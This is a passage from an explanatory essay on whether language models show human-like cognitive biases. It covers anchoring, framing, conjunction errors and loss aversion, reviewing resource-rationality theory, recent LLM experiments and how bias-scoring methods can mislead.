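People also remember the beginning and end of a list best, but they have to recall items they can no longer see, whereas a transformer still has the whole text in its input. The similar pattern therefore doesn't imply a similar cause. Human writing could still contribute to the transformer's bias, because writers often put important information at the beginning or end, and a model could learn to give those positions more weight. Researchers could test whether the bias is machine-specific by training networks of different designs on the same text, with the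 important information placed at random. A recurrent network, which reads one token at a time and keeps a running summary, should tend to favour recent tokens instead, and a network designed to ignore order couldn't have the bias.

### Can a suitable cost explain anything?

Davis and Marcus make a more basic objection to resource rationality. They argue that the brain's structure limits everything it does, so a theorist who looks hard enough can always find some limit that makes an error look optimal. They also point to errors that don't look like good uses of limited thought, noting that parachutists have forgotten to pull their ripcords and people have died taking selfies.

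In the anchoring model, the leftover error is $c/\ln(1/r)$, where $c$ is the cost of a step and $r$ is the share of the error that remains after each step. If each step removes 10% of the error, a leftover of 5 units implies a cost of about 0.5, and a leftover of 50 implies a cost of about 5. Some cost fits any leftover error, so one measurement can't test the theory, but a second measurement can. If the leftover is 9.5 units and the same person then faces a problem in which each step removes only 5% of the error, the theory predicts a leftover of about 19.5 units. No positive cost would make this model overshoot the right answer, so it can't explain every error unless the theorist is also free to change the procedure.

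Lieder and Griffiths reply that resource rationality is a method for finding out how the mind works, and that they don't claim people are perfectly resource-rational. They add that any proposed limit must be supported by independent evidence or be tested separately. They also say that a few bad decisions can't refute the theory, because it concerns average performance over all the situations a mind is adapted to. Human memory, for example, may be better suited to navigation and social life than to remembering ten-digit numbers.

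That last answer gives the theorist another assumption to adjust, since nobody can measure the ancestral environment precisely. Still, the method sometimes shows that people fall short of the optimum. Lieder and Griffiths report that in experiments where people judge which way dots are moving, they gather more evidence than the best trade-off between speed and accuracy requires.

In another commentary, Cvetomir Dimov raises the harder problem that researchers know little about the mind's limits, because even simple behaviour involves many processes at once. Lieder and Griffiths agree, and suggest working out what people's mental resources are by assuming that people use them well. That may be a good way to generate hypotheses, but the data used to infer the resources can't also show that the assumption is true.

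*Closing the Loop in Cognitive Science* (Fleig-Goldstein, 2026) defends the strategy by comparing it with astronomy. Astronomers inferred an unseen planet, Neptune, because Uranus did not move quite as Newton's theory predicted. Many masses and positions could have explained the discrepancy, just as many costs can explain a bias, so an inferred cost should also improve predictions elsewhere. In one example, people sort objects as if they kept a single guess in mind, although simulated agents with ten guesses did better. The philosopher Thomas Icard calculated that one guess would still be best if keeping a second guess cost more than 1–2% of the value of a correct prediction. Fleig-Goldstein says that using such a cost to predict behaviour in other tasks remains a challenge for future research.

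Fleig-Goldstein also counts anchoring as a success for the theory, because it reproduces the findings on when paying people reduces the bias. But the inferred number of steps varies so much between experiments that this evidence is weaker than it seems. Artificial agents allow a better test, because researchers can set a network's size, its number of steps or its penalty for complexity in advance.

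### The best shortcut may be too hard to find

Resource rationality is meant to address the problem that ideal reasoning takes too long. But finding the best use of limited resources is itself an optimisation problem, and taking the time and computation spent on reasoning into account usually makes a problem harder. Lieder and Griffiths leave most of this optimisation to evolution, development and learning, and they accept that deciding optimally how much to think is even less tractable than deciding optimally what to do. A resource-rational person will therefore sometimes be too impulsive and sometimes think too long.

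Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020), in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, argue that this only moves the difficulty from the mind to evolution. They model evolution as a search through a class of possible minds, each of which needs some amount of resources to run. Each action in each situation has a score from 0 to 1, and the search must find a mind that reaches some minimum average score without needing more resources than are available. They prove that this problem is NP-hard for resource-rational minds, even if the minimum is well below the best possible score. Random mutation doesn't get around the result, because random search can't reliably solve such problems quickly either.

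Rich and colleagues prove this by showing how to turn any case of a known hard puzzle into a problem of finding a suitable mind. In the puzzle, you have a collection of groups of three objects and must pick groups that together contain every object exactly once. A fast method for finding suitable minds would therefore also solve the puzzle quickly. By the same standard, a mind that always maximises expected utility is easy to find, because a short program that tries every action and picks the best would do, although running it could take longer than the age of the universe.

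Another defence is that people only behave as if they had done the optimal calculation. *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of "as if"-explanations* (van Rooij, Wright and colleagues, 2018) examines five interpretations of this idea and finds that none avoids the problem. *Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations* (van Rooij, Wright and Wareham, 2010) argues that saying people use heuristics to solve the intractable problem doesn't help either. If a fast heuristic gives different answers from the theory, the theory misdescribes what the mind computes, and researchers should change it.

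Like the earlier results on inference, these proofs concern the worst case. They rule out a fast method that finds a good mind for every environment, but our environment may be an easy one, as Rich and colleagues suspect. The proofs still remove any guarantee that evolution finds the best shortcuts, and neural network training has no such guarantee either.

Most of the predictions in the table don't require an agent to use its computation optimally. For example, an agent that adjusts gradually from an anchor and stops before reaching the right answer will end up too close to the anchor, whether or not it stopped at the best moment. More steps should reduce the bias in both cases. But the exact size of the bias depends on when the agent stops, so calculations that assume optimal stopping are a poor guide to how strongly a real agent will anchor.

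## Do language models anchor as the theory predicts?

If a language model answers a question by adjusting from a number in its prompt, that number should have more influence when the model is less sure of the answer, as in the random-walk model of human anchoring. *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models* (Owusu and Feldman, 2026) tested this prediction on six small models, three from the Llama family with about 8 billion parameters each and three from the Qwen family with about 7 billion. Each set of three consisted of a base model, a version post-trained on instructions, and a "distilled" version trained further on the output of a larger reasoning model.

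The 50 questions and their anchors came from a collection of human anchoring experiments. One question asks how old Mahatma Gandhi was when he died. Each model received the question alone, then after a sentence reporting that a slot machine had stopped on 64, and then after the same sentence with 79. Owusu and Feldman did not let the models write an answer. They calculated how probable each model found nine possible answers: 64, 67, 70, 72, 74, 76, 77, 78 (the correct one) and 79. They then measured how much probability the anchor had moved from some answers to others:

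$$\text{shift} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i} \big|\,P(y_i \mid \text{anchor}) - P(y_i \mid \text{no anchor})\,\big|$$

If the anchor raises the probability of 64 from 10% to 25%, and the other eight answers together lose those 15 percentage points, the shift is 0.15. A model's certainty was the highest probability it gave to any answer when no anchor was shown. Its error was the distance between its average answer and the truth.

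Anchors shifted the models' answers less when the models were more certain, with each standard deviation of certainty associated with a shift about 0.04 smaller. Accuracy made no detectable difference once certainty was taken into account, so the slot machine's number should shift a model that is certain Gandhi died at 70 about as little as one that is equally certain he died at 78. Both results held when Owusu and Feldman extended the test to 99 questions.

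High anchors also moved more probability than low ones. The random-walk model treats upward and downward adjustments alike, so it could explain this difference only if the high anchors were further from the language models' own estimates.

Instruction tuning strengthened the link between certainty and resistance in Qwen but not in Llama. In Qwen, the reduction in the shift for each standard deviation of certainty grew from 0.023 to 0.084. In Llama, it was almost the same before instruction tuning (0.055) and after it (0.053). When Owusu and Feldman pooled the two base models, the reduction was only 0.012, which could easily be chance, compared with 0.084 for the instruction-tuned models and 0.066 for the distilled ones. This made post-training seem to strengthen the link more generally, but pooling had hidden the link within each base model because their certainties were on different scales.

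Part of the shift in the instruction-tuned models may not be anchoring, because the measure counts any movement of probability, including general instability. The base models' average answers moved toward the anchor on at least 92% of questions. After a low anchor, the instruction-tuned Llama's average answer moved toward it on 64% of questions, and the instruction-tuned Qwen's on 50%, which is no better than chance.

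This test includes the number but, unlike the wheel-of-fortune experiment, doesn't require a comparison with it. Evidence that such incidental numbers affect people is weak. A much larger replication of one 2008 study found no effect, according to *Is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong.

### Three readings of the same shift

Owusu and Feldman suggest that the link with certainty may reflect a trade-off between uncertainty and computation, as in resource-rational theories of human anchoring. On this reading, the model starts near the anchor and runs out of computation steps before it reaches its own best estimate.

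The model may instead be treating the number as evidence. Suppose its own estimate of Gandhi's age is good to within 2 years, and it treats the 64 as a hint good to within 20. By Bayes' rule, its estimate should move 1% of the way toward the hint. If its own estimate is only good to within 10 years, it should move 20% of the way. Uncertain models would therefore move more even if their computation were unlimited.

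The model may instead be copying. Writers repeat themselves, so a network that learns to predict text learns to raise the probability of words and numbers that have already appeared. Suppose that mentioning 64 as Gandhi's age triples its weight relative to the other eight answers. If the model initially gives all nine answers the same probability, 64 rises from 11% to 27%, a shift of 0.16. If it gives 92% to one of the other answers and 1% to each of the rest, 64 rises from 1% to 3%, a shift of 0.02. The shift is the same whether or not the 92% is on the right answer. Copying can therefore produce both main findings, that models anchor less when they are more certain and that accuracy doesn't reduce anchoring.

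A shift in the average answer toward the anchor doesn't rule out copying either. In the example with equal probabilities, the average falls from 73 to 71.4, even though only the answer 64 has become more probable.

Other observations would separate the readings better:

| Change | Early stopping | Number as evidence | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model is less sure of the answer | Larger shift | Larger shift | Larger shift |
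| The number comes from a reliable source instead of a random one | Little change | Much larger shift | Little change |
| The anchor is not one of the possible answers | Nearby answers still gain | Nearby answers still gain | Little or no shift |
| The model gets more steps before answering | Smaller shift | Same shift | No clear prediction |

Owusu and Feldman's test always included both anchors among the nine answers, so it doesn't allow the third comparison. That comparison would be easy to make by leaving 64 off the list and checking whether 67 and 70 become more likely answers.

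### Random numbers and reliable sources

Changing where the number comes from is the best available test of the evidence reading. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) did this with 50 factual questions, using anchors equal to the true answer multiplied or divided by 1.5. If the true answer was 900, the anchors were 1,350 and 600. In one condition, the prompt described the number as the output of an unrelated random-number generator and asked whether the answer was higher or lower. In the other, the same number came from a "reliable reference source". Jhang calculated the anchoring index from logarithms, so it compares ratios instead of differences.

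| Model | Index with a random number | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.95 | −0.23 to 2.23 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.04 | −0.94 to 0.98 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low reasoning | 0.04 | −0.05 to 0.18 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high reasoning | 0.03 | 0.01 to 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.02 | −0.07 to 0.10 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.03 | −0.16 to 0.09 |

Judged by the average index alone, Qwen3-8B, a small model that answered without reasoning first, anchored almost completely and the larger models hardly anchored at all, but the estimate for Qwen3-8B is very uncertain. Its interval runs from a slight move away from the anchors to a shift of more than twice the distance between them. A few extreme answers can make an interval this wide. If a model's two estimates for one question differ by a factor of 1,000, that question alone adds 0.17 to the average index. The interval for gpt-oss-120b is nearly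 as wide, so its low index isn't good evidence of resistance to anchoring.

When the number was labeled as coming from a reliable source, the index rose to 0.43 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.49 for Sonnet 5.5. With a true answer of 900, an index of 0.45 could mean estimates of 1,080 after the high anchor and 750 after the low one. The numbers were the same in both conditions, so copying the number or adjusting from it doesn't explain why the label had such a large effect. The best explanation is that these two models treated the number as evidence. The label had a smaller effect on Gemini 3.8 Flash with low reasoning, and no clear effect with high reasoning.

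Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, compared relevant and irrelevant numbers in 11 models from 2024 and 2025. Their dataset, SynAnchors, contains 60 questions with a two-step procedure: the model says, for example, whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, and then estimates how many it has. Another 40 questions follow an irrelevant number, such as a slot machine stopping on 114 before a question about the weight of a pelican. The researchers sampled up to 100 answers per condition and counted a question as anchored if the difference was statistically significant and exceeded a set size. Overall, between 22% and 61% of questions met this standard, depending on the model. Four of the models show the trend:

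| Model | Anchored after a comparison | Anchored after a slot machine |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 48% | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 13% |
| Qwen3-235B, with reasoning | 33% | 5% |

The two columns use different measures, so it is safer to compare models within a column. In the stronger models, irrelevant numbers lose most of their effect and relevant ones lose only some, as we would expect if stronger models are better at telling which numbers are informative. The smallest models may be copying the number or may just be unstable. The slot-machine measure doesn't separate the two, because it counts any change of more than 20%, even one away from the number.

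AnchorBench, which Yiderigun Borjigin and colleagues presented in 2026, makes the same distinction. Jhang describes it as separating plausible anchors from irrelevant ones across several ways of putting a number into a prompt. Without that separation, a high anchoring score could mean either that irrelevant numbers easily sway a model or that it makes reasonable use of plausible ones.

Anchoring in price negotiations is hard to attribute to limited computation. A seller's opening price carries some information about what the seller will accept, so even a buyer with unlimited time to think should respond to it. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) instructed models playing sellers to exploit anchoring. They found that it influences language models as it does people, though the effect was weaker in models that reason before answering.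 The same difficulty applies to AI graders that see an earlier score, which can also be informative. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), seven of eight graders gave different marks when they saw one.

### When the model already knows the answer

The low indices for GPT-6.1 Sol and Sonnet 5.5 are weaker evidence against early stopping than they look. On all three readings, a random number should not change a model's answer if the model is certain of it. In a pilot with ten other questions, Jhang found that without an anchor, GPT-6.1 Sol answered correctly in 80% of trials and Sonnet 5.5 in 70%. Jhang therefore dropped the planned significance tests of anchoring for GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and reported their results only descriptively.

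Prior knowledge makes the effect of the reliable source more striking, though. Suppose GPT-6.1 Sol could also answer 80% of the questions in the main test correctly without the source, and kept those answers. Even if it moved all the way to the source's number on all the remaining questions, its index would be only 0.20, less than half of what Jhang measured. So it probably moved away from some answers it would otherwise have got right. It relied too much on a source that was wrong every time, and more steps of calculation wouldn't necessarily correct that.

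A model can also appear immune to anchoring because the experimenter sees only its final answer. In a pricing task in *Anchoring Bias in Generative AI*, the anchoring index was 13% for GPT-4o and 6% for GPT-4.5, while the other models gave the same answer whatever the anchor. If a model always reports its most probable answer, an anchor could cut that answer's probability from 90% to 60% without changing the report. In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo (2025) looked at the probabilities and found that anchors shift the whole distribution of possible outputs.

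A better test of the uncertainty prediction would use questions that no model could have looked up, such as quantities in an invented town, and vary how much evidence the prompt gives about them. Experimenters could then make the same question easy or hard for every model instead of relying on existing differences in certainty. Huang and colleagues came close to this when they gave two models helpful background information that did not include the answer. On the two-step questions, the average anchoring index went from 0.39 to 0.41 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.46 to 0.42 in Qwen2.5-7B. The background had no consistent effect on anchoring, but it may not have made the models any more certain.

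### Following the anchor through the network

Researchers can also look for the anchor's influence inside a model. In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) turned 100 estimation questions into multiple-choice problems with nine options and gave them to the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama and Qwen. The models answered with a letter, and the researchers shuffled the options to cancel out any preference for particular letters or positions. In the control prompt, a string of Xs replaced the anchor, which was a number from a slot machine.

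All four models' answers moved toward the anchors on average. Since the options ran from the low anchor to the high one, adding the two movements gives a rough anchoring index. It was about 25% for the base Qwen and 34% for its instruction-tuned version, but only 8% and 9% for the two Llamas.

To find out how the number reached the answer, Owusu and colleagues treated each network as a graph. Its nodes are the attention heads, which collect information from other tokens, and the blocks that process each token separately. Its edges are the connections between them. The method has four steps:

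1. Run the model on the control prompt and on the anchored prompt, and record the activity in each.
2. Give each connection a score for how much it helps the anchor's option compete with the correct one.
3. Run the control prompt again, keeping only the highest-scoring connections as they were and replacing everything else with activity from the anchored run.
4. Measure how much of the difference between the two original runs this recovers.

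If a small set of connections recovers most of the difference, the anchor acts mainly through that set. Connections explained the effect much better than individual components did, so there seems to be no single component that could be removed to eliminate anchoring. About two-thirds of the top 5% of connections for low anchors were also in the top 5% for high anchors, and the connections found with one kind of anchor worked almost as well for the other.

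Instruction tuning changed the route more. With low anchors, the base Qwen's own top 5% of connections recovered 92% of the difference, but the top 5% from its instruction-tuned version recovered only 29% when Owusu and colleagues tried them in the base model. The route's depth also differed between model families, with most of the influence in the earlier layers in Llama and in the middle and later layers in Qwen.

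These results limit how simple the copying can be. A model that answers with a letter can't just repeat the number 64, although it could still find the option that matches the number in the slot-machine sentence and choose its letter. A model that only matched numbers should move toward the anchor however many options there are, but the instruction-tuned Qwen didn't when it had only two. Its answers moved away from both anchors, by 11% of the range after a low anchor and 42% after a high one. They moved in the expected direction for both anchors on 2% of questions, compared with 66% when there were nine options. Perhaps instruction tuning trained this model to treat a number placed before a question as unreliable, but nobody has tested that.

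### Does a single pass contain any adjustment?

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, 28 in these Qwen models and 32 in the Llamas, and each layer revises the internal state it receives from the one below. A single pass can't add layers when the anchor is far from the answer, so it is like a person who takes the same number of steps for every problem.

But the forward pass counts as adjustment only if the estimate starts near the anchor and moves away from it layer by layer. In that case, if we could read the estimate of Gandhi's age at death after each layer, it should start close to 64 and rise toward 78. If the anchor works as a hint or is copied, the network may recall something about Gandhi first and then mix in the 64.

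Neither tracing study measured such a series of estimates. Huang and colleagues traced ten anchored questions through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found that the anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" affected the answer only through activity before the middle layers. That agrees with the early route in Llama, but locating where the model uses the anchor doesn't establish that an estimate starts from it. They associate this stage with combining tokens into meaningful units, so there may not yet be any estimate to adjust. The later route in Qwen is harder to reconcile with the anchor being the starting point for the whole calculation, though the adjustment could begin partway through the network.

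A simpler experiment would vary the anchor over many values without changing the inside of the network. If the model adjusts from the anchor in a fixed number of steps, its error should grow roughly in proportion to the anchor's distance from its own estimate, at least until the anchor becomes extreme. If the model copies the anchor, probability should increase only at the anchor itself, wherever it is. If the model treats the number as evidence, a slot machine stopping on 640 should have little effect on its estimate of Gandhi's age, because 640 is absurd as a hint about someone's age. Owusu and Feldman and Jhang used only two anchors for each question, too few to distinguish these patterns.

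A model could also adjust in its reasoning tokens, for example by writing that 64 seems too low and then trying 70 and 75. The little evidence available suggests otherwise. Huang and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning mentioned the anchor less on questions where the anchor had little effect. If R1 reduced the effect by adjusting further from the anchor, we would expect it to discuss the number more on those questions. R1 seems instead to have been least affected when it worked from other information.

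## Do language models share human framing effects, loss aversion and probability errors?

Some biases are mistakes about facts, and others are preferences. A person who thinks a woman is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller is wrong, and should be able to see why with enough thought. A person who refuses an even chance of winning $120 or losing $100 may just hate losing, and more thought won't necessarily change that. If a language model's bias comes from limited computation, it should fade as models become more capable. We don't have the same reason to expect a preference to fade, especially if the model learned it from people.

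### Better beliefs, more human preferences

*Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families on ten questions about beliefs and six about preferences. These models date from 2022 to 2024, several generations behind current ones. Each model answered each question 100 times. The researchers counted an answer as rational if it fitted Bayes' rule and expected utility, and as human-like if it matched the most common human error.

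Newer and larger models gave more rational answers to belief questions, but more human-like and less rational answers to preference questions. Gemini 1.0 Pro gave mostly rational answers to two of the ten belief questions, the small Gemini 1.5 Flash to five, and the large Gemini 1.5 Pro to all ten. Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one of the six preference questions, the small Claude 3 Haiku to three, and the large Claude 3 Opus to four. Across the four families, newer large models were about 41 percentage points more likely than older ones to answer a belief question rationally, but about 23 points less likely to do so on a preference question.

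The large models still differed from each other, as the shares of human-like answers to six of the questions show:

| Question | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction fallacy (belief) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Base-rate neglect (belief) | 0% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Anchoring (belief) | 0% | 57% | 0% | 100% |
| Gambling with losses but not gains (preference) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
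| Loss aversion (preference) | 0% | 66% | 88% | 0% |
| Preferring known odds to unknown ones (preference) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

(Claude 3 Opus's other answers about base rates were also wrong, but not in the human way.)

The question about gambling with losses has the same structure as the disease problem but uses money. In one version, you have received $1,000 and choose between a certain $500 more and an even chance of $1,000 more. In the other, you have received $2,000 and choose between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000. In both versions, the choice is between ending up with $1,500 for certain and an even chance of ending up with $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the certain amount in the first version and gamble in the second, and three of the four large models made the same choices every time.

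These models saw both versions, unlike most people given the disease problem, although the prompt told them to treat each as completely separate. Their answers don't prove they were irrational, because the certain amount and the gamble have the same average payoff, so an agent that cares only about the average can choose either. But an agent with no preference between them would not have switched in the same direction as people 100 times out of 100.

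The improvement in beliefs also had limits. Bini and colleagues showed six of the models charts of a series in which each number is a fixed share of the previous one, plus random noise. If the share is 0.6 and the latest number is 50, the best forecast is 30 for the next number but only about 4 for the number five steps ahead, because the influence of the 50 shrinks at every step. People overestimate how much of the latest number will carry over, and the three smaller models did too. The three larger ones forecast the next number well but made this error when forecasting five steps ahead. The series were generated for the experiment, so the models couldn't have read the answers anywhere. The larger models' error on the harder forecast is therefore better evidence for limited computation than a wrong answer to a famous question.

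### Famous questions and new ones

A model that solves the Linda problem may have worked out the answer or remembered it. *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2022) found that GPT-3, an early model, committed the conjunction fallacy in the Linda problem but gave approximately the right answer to the taxi-cab problem. Limited computation would more likely cause errors on the taxi-cab problem, because it takes several steps of arithmetic while the Linda problem takes none. GPT-3 may have been repeating what people usually write about each problem.

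Its successor, GPT-3.5, did no better on a similar question. In *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?* (2023), it rated a woman as more likely to be "an artist who likes to read" than "an artist" in 18 of 20 trials, and 10 of 20 people did the same. *Humans in Humans Out* (2023) changed the wording and numbers of classic problems before testing GPT models, partly because the originals might be common in the training data.

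In 2026, Jhang wrote new problems to test the six current model configurations from the anchoring experiments. In the base-rate problems, a condition affects 1%, 10% or 30% of cases. In one version, the test for the condition detects 90% of true cases and gives a false alarm in 10% of the others, so the correct probabilities after a positive result are 8%, 50% and 79%. The models' answers rose with the base rate almost exactly as Bayes' rule requires, whereas an agent that ignored base rates would give the same answer all three times.

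Those prompts set out the numbers in a structured form. When Jhang put such problems into prose and turned off reasoning, GPT-4o mini's answers were off by an average of 11 percentage points and Qwen3-8B's by 30, although this pilot used only four problems per condition. Prompting GPT-4o mini to focus explicitly on the updated probability cut its error to 6 points. The models did much worse when they had to find the relevant numbers and combine them without intermediate steps, as we would expect if computation were the limit. But we can't tell from the average error whether they neglected the base rate, neglected the test, or made some other mistake.

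A model may err by repeating a number from the story, as people do when they answer the cab problem with the witness's 80%. Jhang asked for answers on scales smaller than 0 to 100, which made it harder to repeat a percentage. The models' answers then matched numbers in the story much less often, but their errors grew. Repetition therefore can't explain all the errors, though the unfamiliar scale may have added some.

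To test for the conjunction fallacy, Jhang wrote new characters in the style of Linda. Tomasz, for example, hikes every weekend with a camera and keeps a notebook of the birds he sees. The model estimates the probability that he drives a long-haul truck, that he belongs to a birdwatching club, and that he does both. In Claude Sonnet 5.5 and in Gemini 3.8 Flash with high reasoning, the average estimate for both was clearly below the estimate for the less likely of the two, as it should be.

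When Jhang asked each question separately, the models' estimates for the conjunction were 2 to 3 points higher, relative to the less likely part, than when they answered all the questions in one response. This held for GPT-6.1 Sol, Sonnet 5.5 and both settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash. The direction of the difference fits the sampling theory, in which the conjunction fallacy depends on drawing fresh samples for each question. People, however, commit the fallacy more often when they see both statements together. Seeing the questions together may simply prompt a model to apply the rule that a conjunction can't be more probable than its parts.

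The sampling theory also predicts that larger samples reduce the fallacy. In Jhang's experiment, asking for five weighted estimates instead of one had no confirmed effect on conjunctions. This is a weak test, because a model that writes five estimates in one response conditions each one on the earlier ones, so they aren't independent samples.

Costello and Watts point out that averages can also hide many conjunction fallacies. Suppose a model rates the conjunction 2 points above its less likely part for 4 of 20 characters, and 10 points below it for the other 16. The model commits the fallacy a fifth of the time, although its average estimate for the conjunction is 7.6 points lower than for the less likely part.

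Language models look worse when individual violations of probability rules are counted. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) compared GPT-5, a 2025 model, with a large dataset of human probability judgments. The study checked for conjunction fallacies, disjunction fallacies (rating "A or B" as less probable than A alone), and cases in which the probabilities of an event and its opposite don't add up to 1. Jhang reports the violation rates as 18.8% for GPT-5 and 58.5% for people.

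GPT-5's remaining errors may also have a different cause from people's. Imannezhad and colleagues found that early "quantum" models of judgment fit its answers better than later versions that include noise. These models use mathematics from quantum physics to describe how considering one question changes a person's answer to the next, so they can produce the conjunction fallacy without random error. The sampling theory and the misreading theory both require random variation, so neither explains GPT-5's fallacies if the noiseless models describe it correctly. However, a good fit to the answers doesn't establish how GPT-5 produced them.

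### Two descriptions of one vote

*Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026), the most recent large study of framing, used a vote rather than a choice involving gains and losses. Everyone alive chooses A or B. Those who choose A survive, and those who choose B die unless about half of people or more choose B. One prompt emphasised that choosing A guarantees your own survival, while the other emphasised that everyone will survive if most people choose B. Each of 82 models answered each prompt 20 times.

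The models chose B in 4.3% of trials with the first wording and 68.8% with the second. The size of the shift varied greatly between families:

| Family | Chose B, own survival emphasised | Chose B, everyone's survival emphasised |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0% | 100% |
| Llama | 0% | 85% |
| Claude | 0% | 71% |
| GPT | 9% | 71% |
| Gemini | 0% | 38% |
| DeepSeek | 25% | 35% |

This supports the prediction that wording will affect any limited agent that sees problems described in different ways. In an exploratory comparison, the change in wording raised the share choosing B from 5% to 81% in models without reasoning, but only from 0.3% to 25% in models with it. The smaller rise with reasoning also fits, because an agent that works out the consequences will notice that A is safe under both wordings. But Wang and Zhang didn't assign reasoning at random, so other differences between the models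 may explain part of the gap.

The shift is less clearly an error. The best choice in this vote depends on what everyone else does, and the wording is evidence of what they will do. Suppose everyone has read the same prompt, and a promise of universal survival will persuade most people to choose B. Choosing B is then safe with that wording but dangerous with the other. In the disease problem, the outcome doesn't depend on how other people respond to the wording, so this argument can't justify a shift there.

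Jhang used a framing test with a right answer. A prompt gave either the success rates or the failure rates of two groups, then asked for the overall success rate. To be consistent, a model only had to subtract the failure rates from 100%. In one set of trials, the models wrote several candidate answers, and asking them to add a weight to each candidate widened the gap between their answers to the two wordings by 3.9 points. So writing more doesn't always make a model more consistent. It probably matters whether the extra text includes any of the necessary calculation.

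### How scoring can create or hide a bias

Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested 20 models for 30 biases, using decisions managers might face. In a typical test, the model answers once with the feature that should trigger the bias and once without it. The score is the difference between the two answers divided by the larger one. If a model allocates 40% of a budget without an anchor but 60% after seeing a high one, it scores 0.33. A negative score means the model's answer shifted in the opposite direction from people's.

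The average score was 0.41 for framing, 0.39 for anchoring and 0.33 for loss aversion. Two of the 30 biases were strongly reversed: status quo bias (a preference for leaving things as they are) and the disposition effect (investors' tendency to sell shares that have gained value and keep those that have lost it).

Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, used a different method to test 45 models for eight biases. They classified each answer as biased or not, without comparing it with a control. Averaged over the eight biases, the share of biased answers ranged from 17.8% in o4-mini, a reasoning model, to 57.3% in the tiny Qwen2.5-0.5B.

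The two scoring methods give opposite results for a model that answers at random. In one of Knipper and colleagues' framing examples, the choice is between a surgeon with an 11% mortality rate and a worse one with an 83% success rate. A model that picked at random would choose the worse surgeon half the time and so appear strongly biased. With Malberg and colleagues' method, random answers cancel out and the average score is zero. The smallest model they tested, Llama 3.2 1B, had surprisingly low bias scores, but it also failed to choose any option in a third of the tests.

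Scoring in one direction can also label a reasonable preference as a bias. In an example from Knipper and colleagues, you can take 100 coins for certain, or gamble on an 80% chance of gaining 200 and a 20% chance of losing 50. The gamble is worth 150 coins on average, and they count choosing the certain 100 as biased. But suppose an agent has 60 coins, and each doubling of its coins is worth the same to it. Taking the certain 100 is worth 1.42 doublings, while the gamble averages only 1.18, because losing would leave the agent with 10 coins. The agent should therefore take the certain 100, which maximises its expected utility.

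In another example, you meet an electrician and a therapist, one in overalls and the other in dress clothes, and have to say which is the therapist. Knipper and colleagues count choosing the person in dress clothes as bias because they consider both people equally likely to be the therapist. But clothes are evidence of a person's job. Suppose half of electricians and one in 50 therapists wear overalls, and the rest wear dress clothes. By Bayes' rule, there is then a 98% chance that the person in dress clothes is the therapist. A model that uses accurate information about how people dress can therefore score worse on tests like this one than a model without that information.

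Schedl, Hertwig and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Effects and Biases in Large Language Models*, raise a more general version of this objection. They argue that researchers often confuse an effect, such as responding to an anchor, with a bias, and overlook uses the effect may have. They also object that these studies often borrow one kind of psychological experiment, even though people's performance depends on the experimental setup. For example, people commit the conjunction fallacy much less often when the question asks about frequencies. A model can therefore look better or worse than people depending on which human experiment it is compared with.

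Models can also follow the rules more closely than people without judging better. Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026) gave more than 20 models and a group of people 11 kinds of causal judgment about two possible causes of one effect. Most of the models followed the rules more closely than the people, who seemed to allow for causes not mentioned in the problem. For example, if you learn that rain or a sprinkler can wet a lawn, that the lawn is wet and that the sprinkler was off, you might conclude that it certainly rained. Someone who also considers dew will be less sure, which departs from the rules of the problem but would lead to better judgments about a real lawn.

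Results for status quo bias depend heavily on test design. The models tested by Malberg and colleagues preferred change, while Jhang cites other experiments in which models preferred the status quo. Jhang suspected that earlier prompts had combined several influences, such as a label for the current option and a hint that someone recommends it. Jhang's experiment tested these separately and told the models that the labels and defaults were random. Under these conditions, the labels and defaults had no confirmed effect, but advice from an informed adviser had a large one. Similarly, in the anchoring results, current models mostly ignored random numbers but relied on numbers from a reliable source.

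### Is there a stable loss aversion to explain?

Loss aversion is the bias that limited computation explains least well, so an agent without human motives shouldn't have it unless it learned it from people. Language models could have learned it this way, but the experimental results conflict. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the loss-averse answer to Bini and colleagues' question 88% of the time, but scored 0.01 on Malberg and colleagues' tests, where GPT-4o scored 0.62. It is hard to describe loss aversion as a preference of the model when it appears in one experiment and not in another.

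In *LLM economicus?*, Ross, Kim and Lo (2024) tried to measure such preferences more precisely by offering models many choices between gambles and certain amounts, then fitting prospect theory's formula to the answers. Of nine models, only GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo switched between the gamble and the certain amount consistently enough for the analysis. The researchers concluded that the models were generally less loss-averse than people. GPT-4 also avoided risk when facing losses, although in Bini and colleagues' experiment it gambled every time it faced them. That experiment used a well-known question from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper, so GPT-4 may have reproduced the usual human answer.

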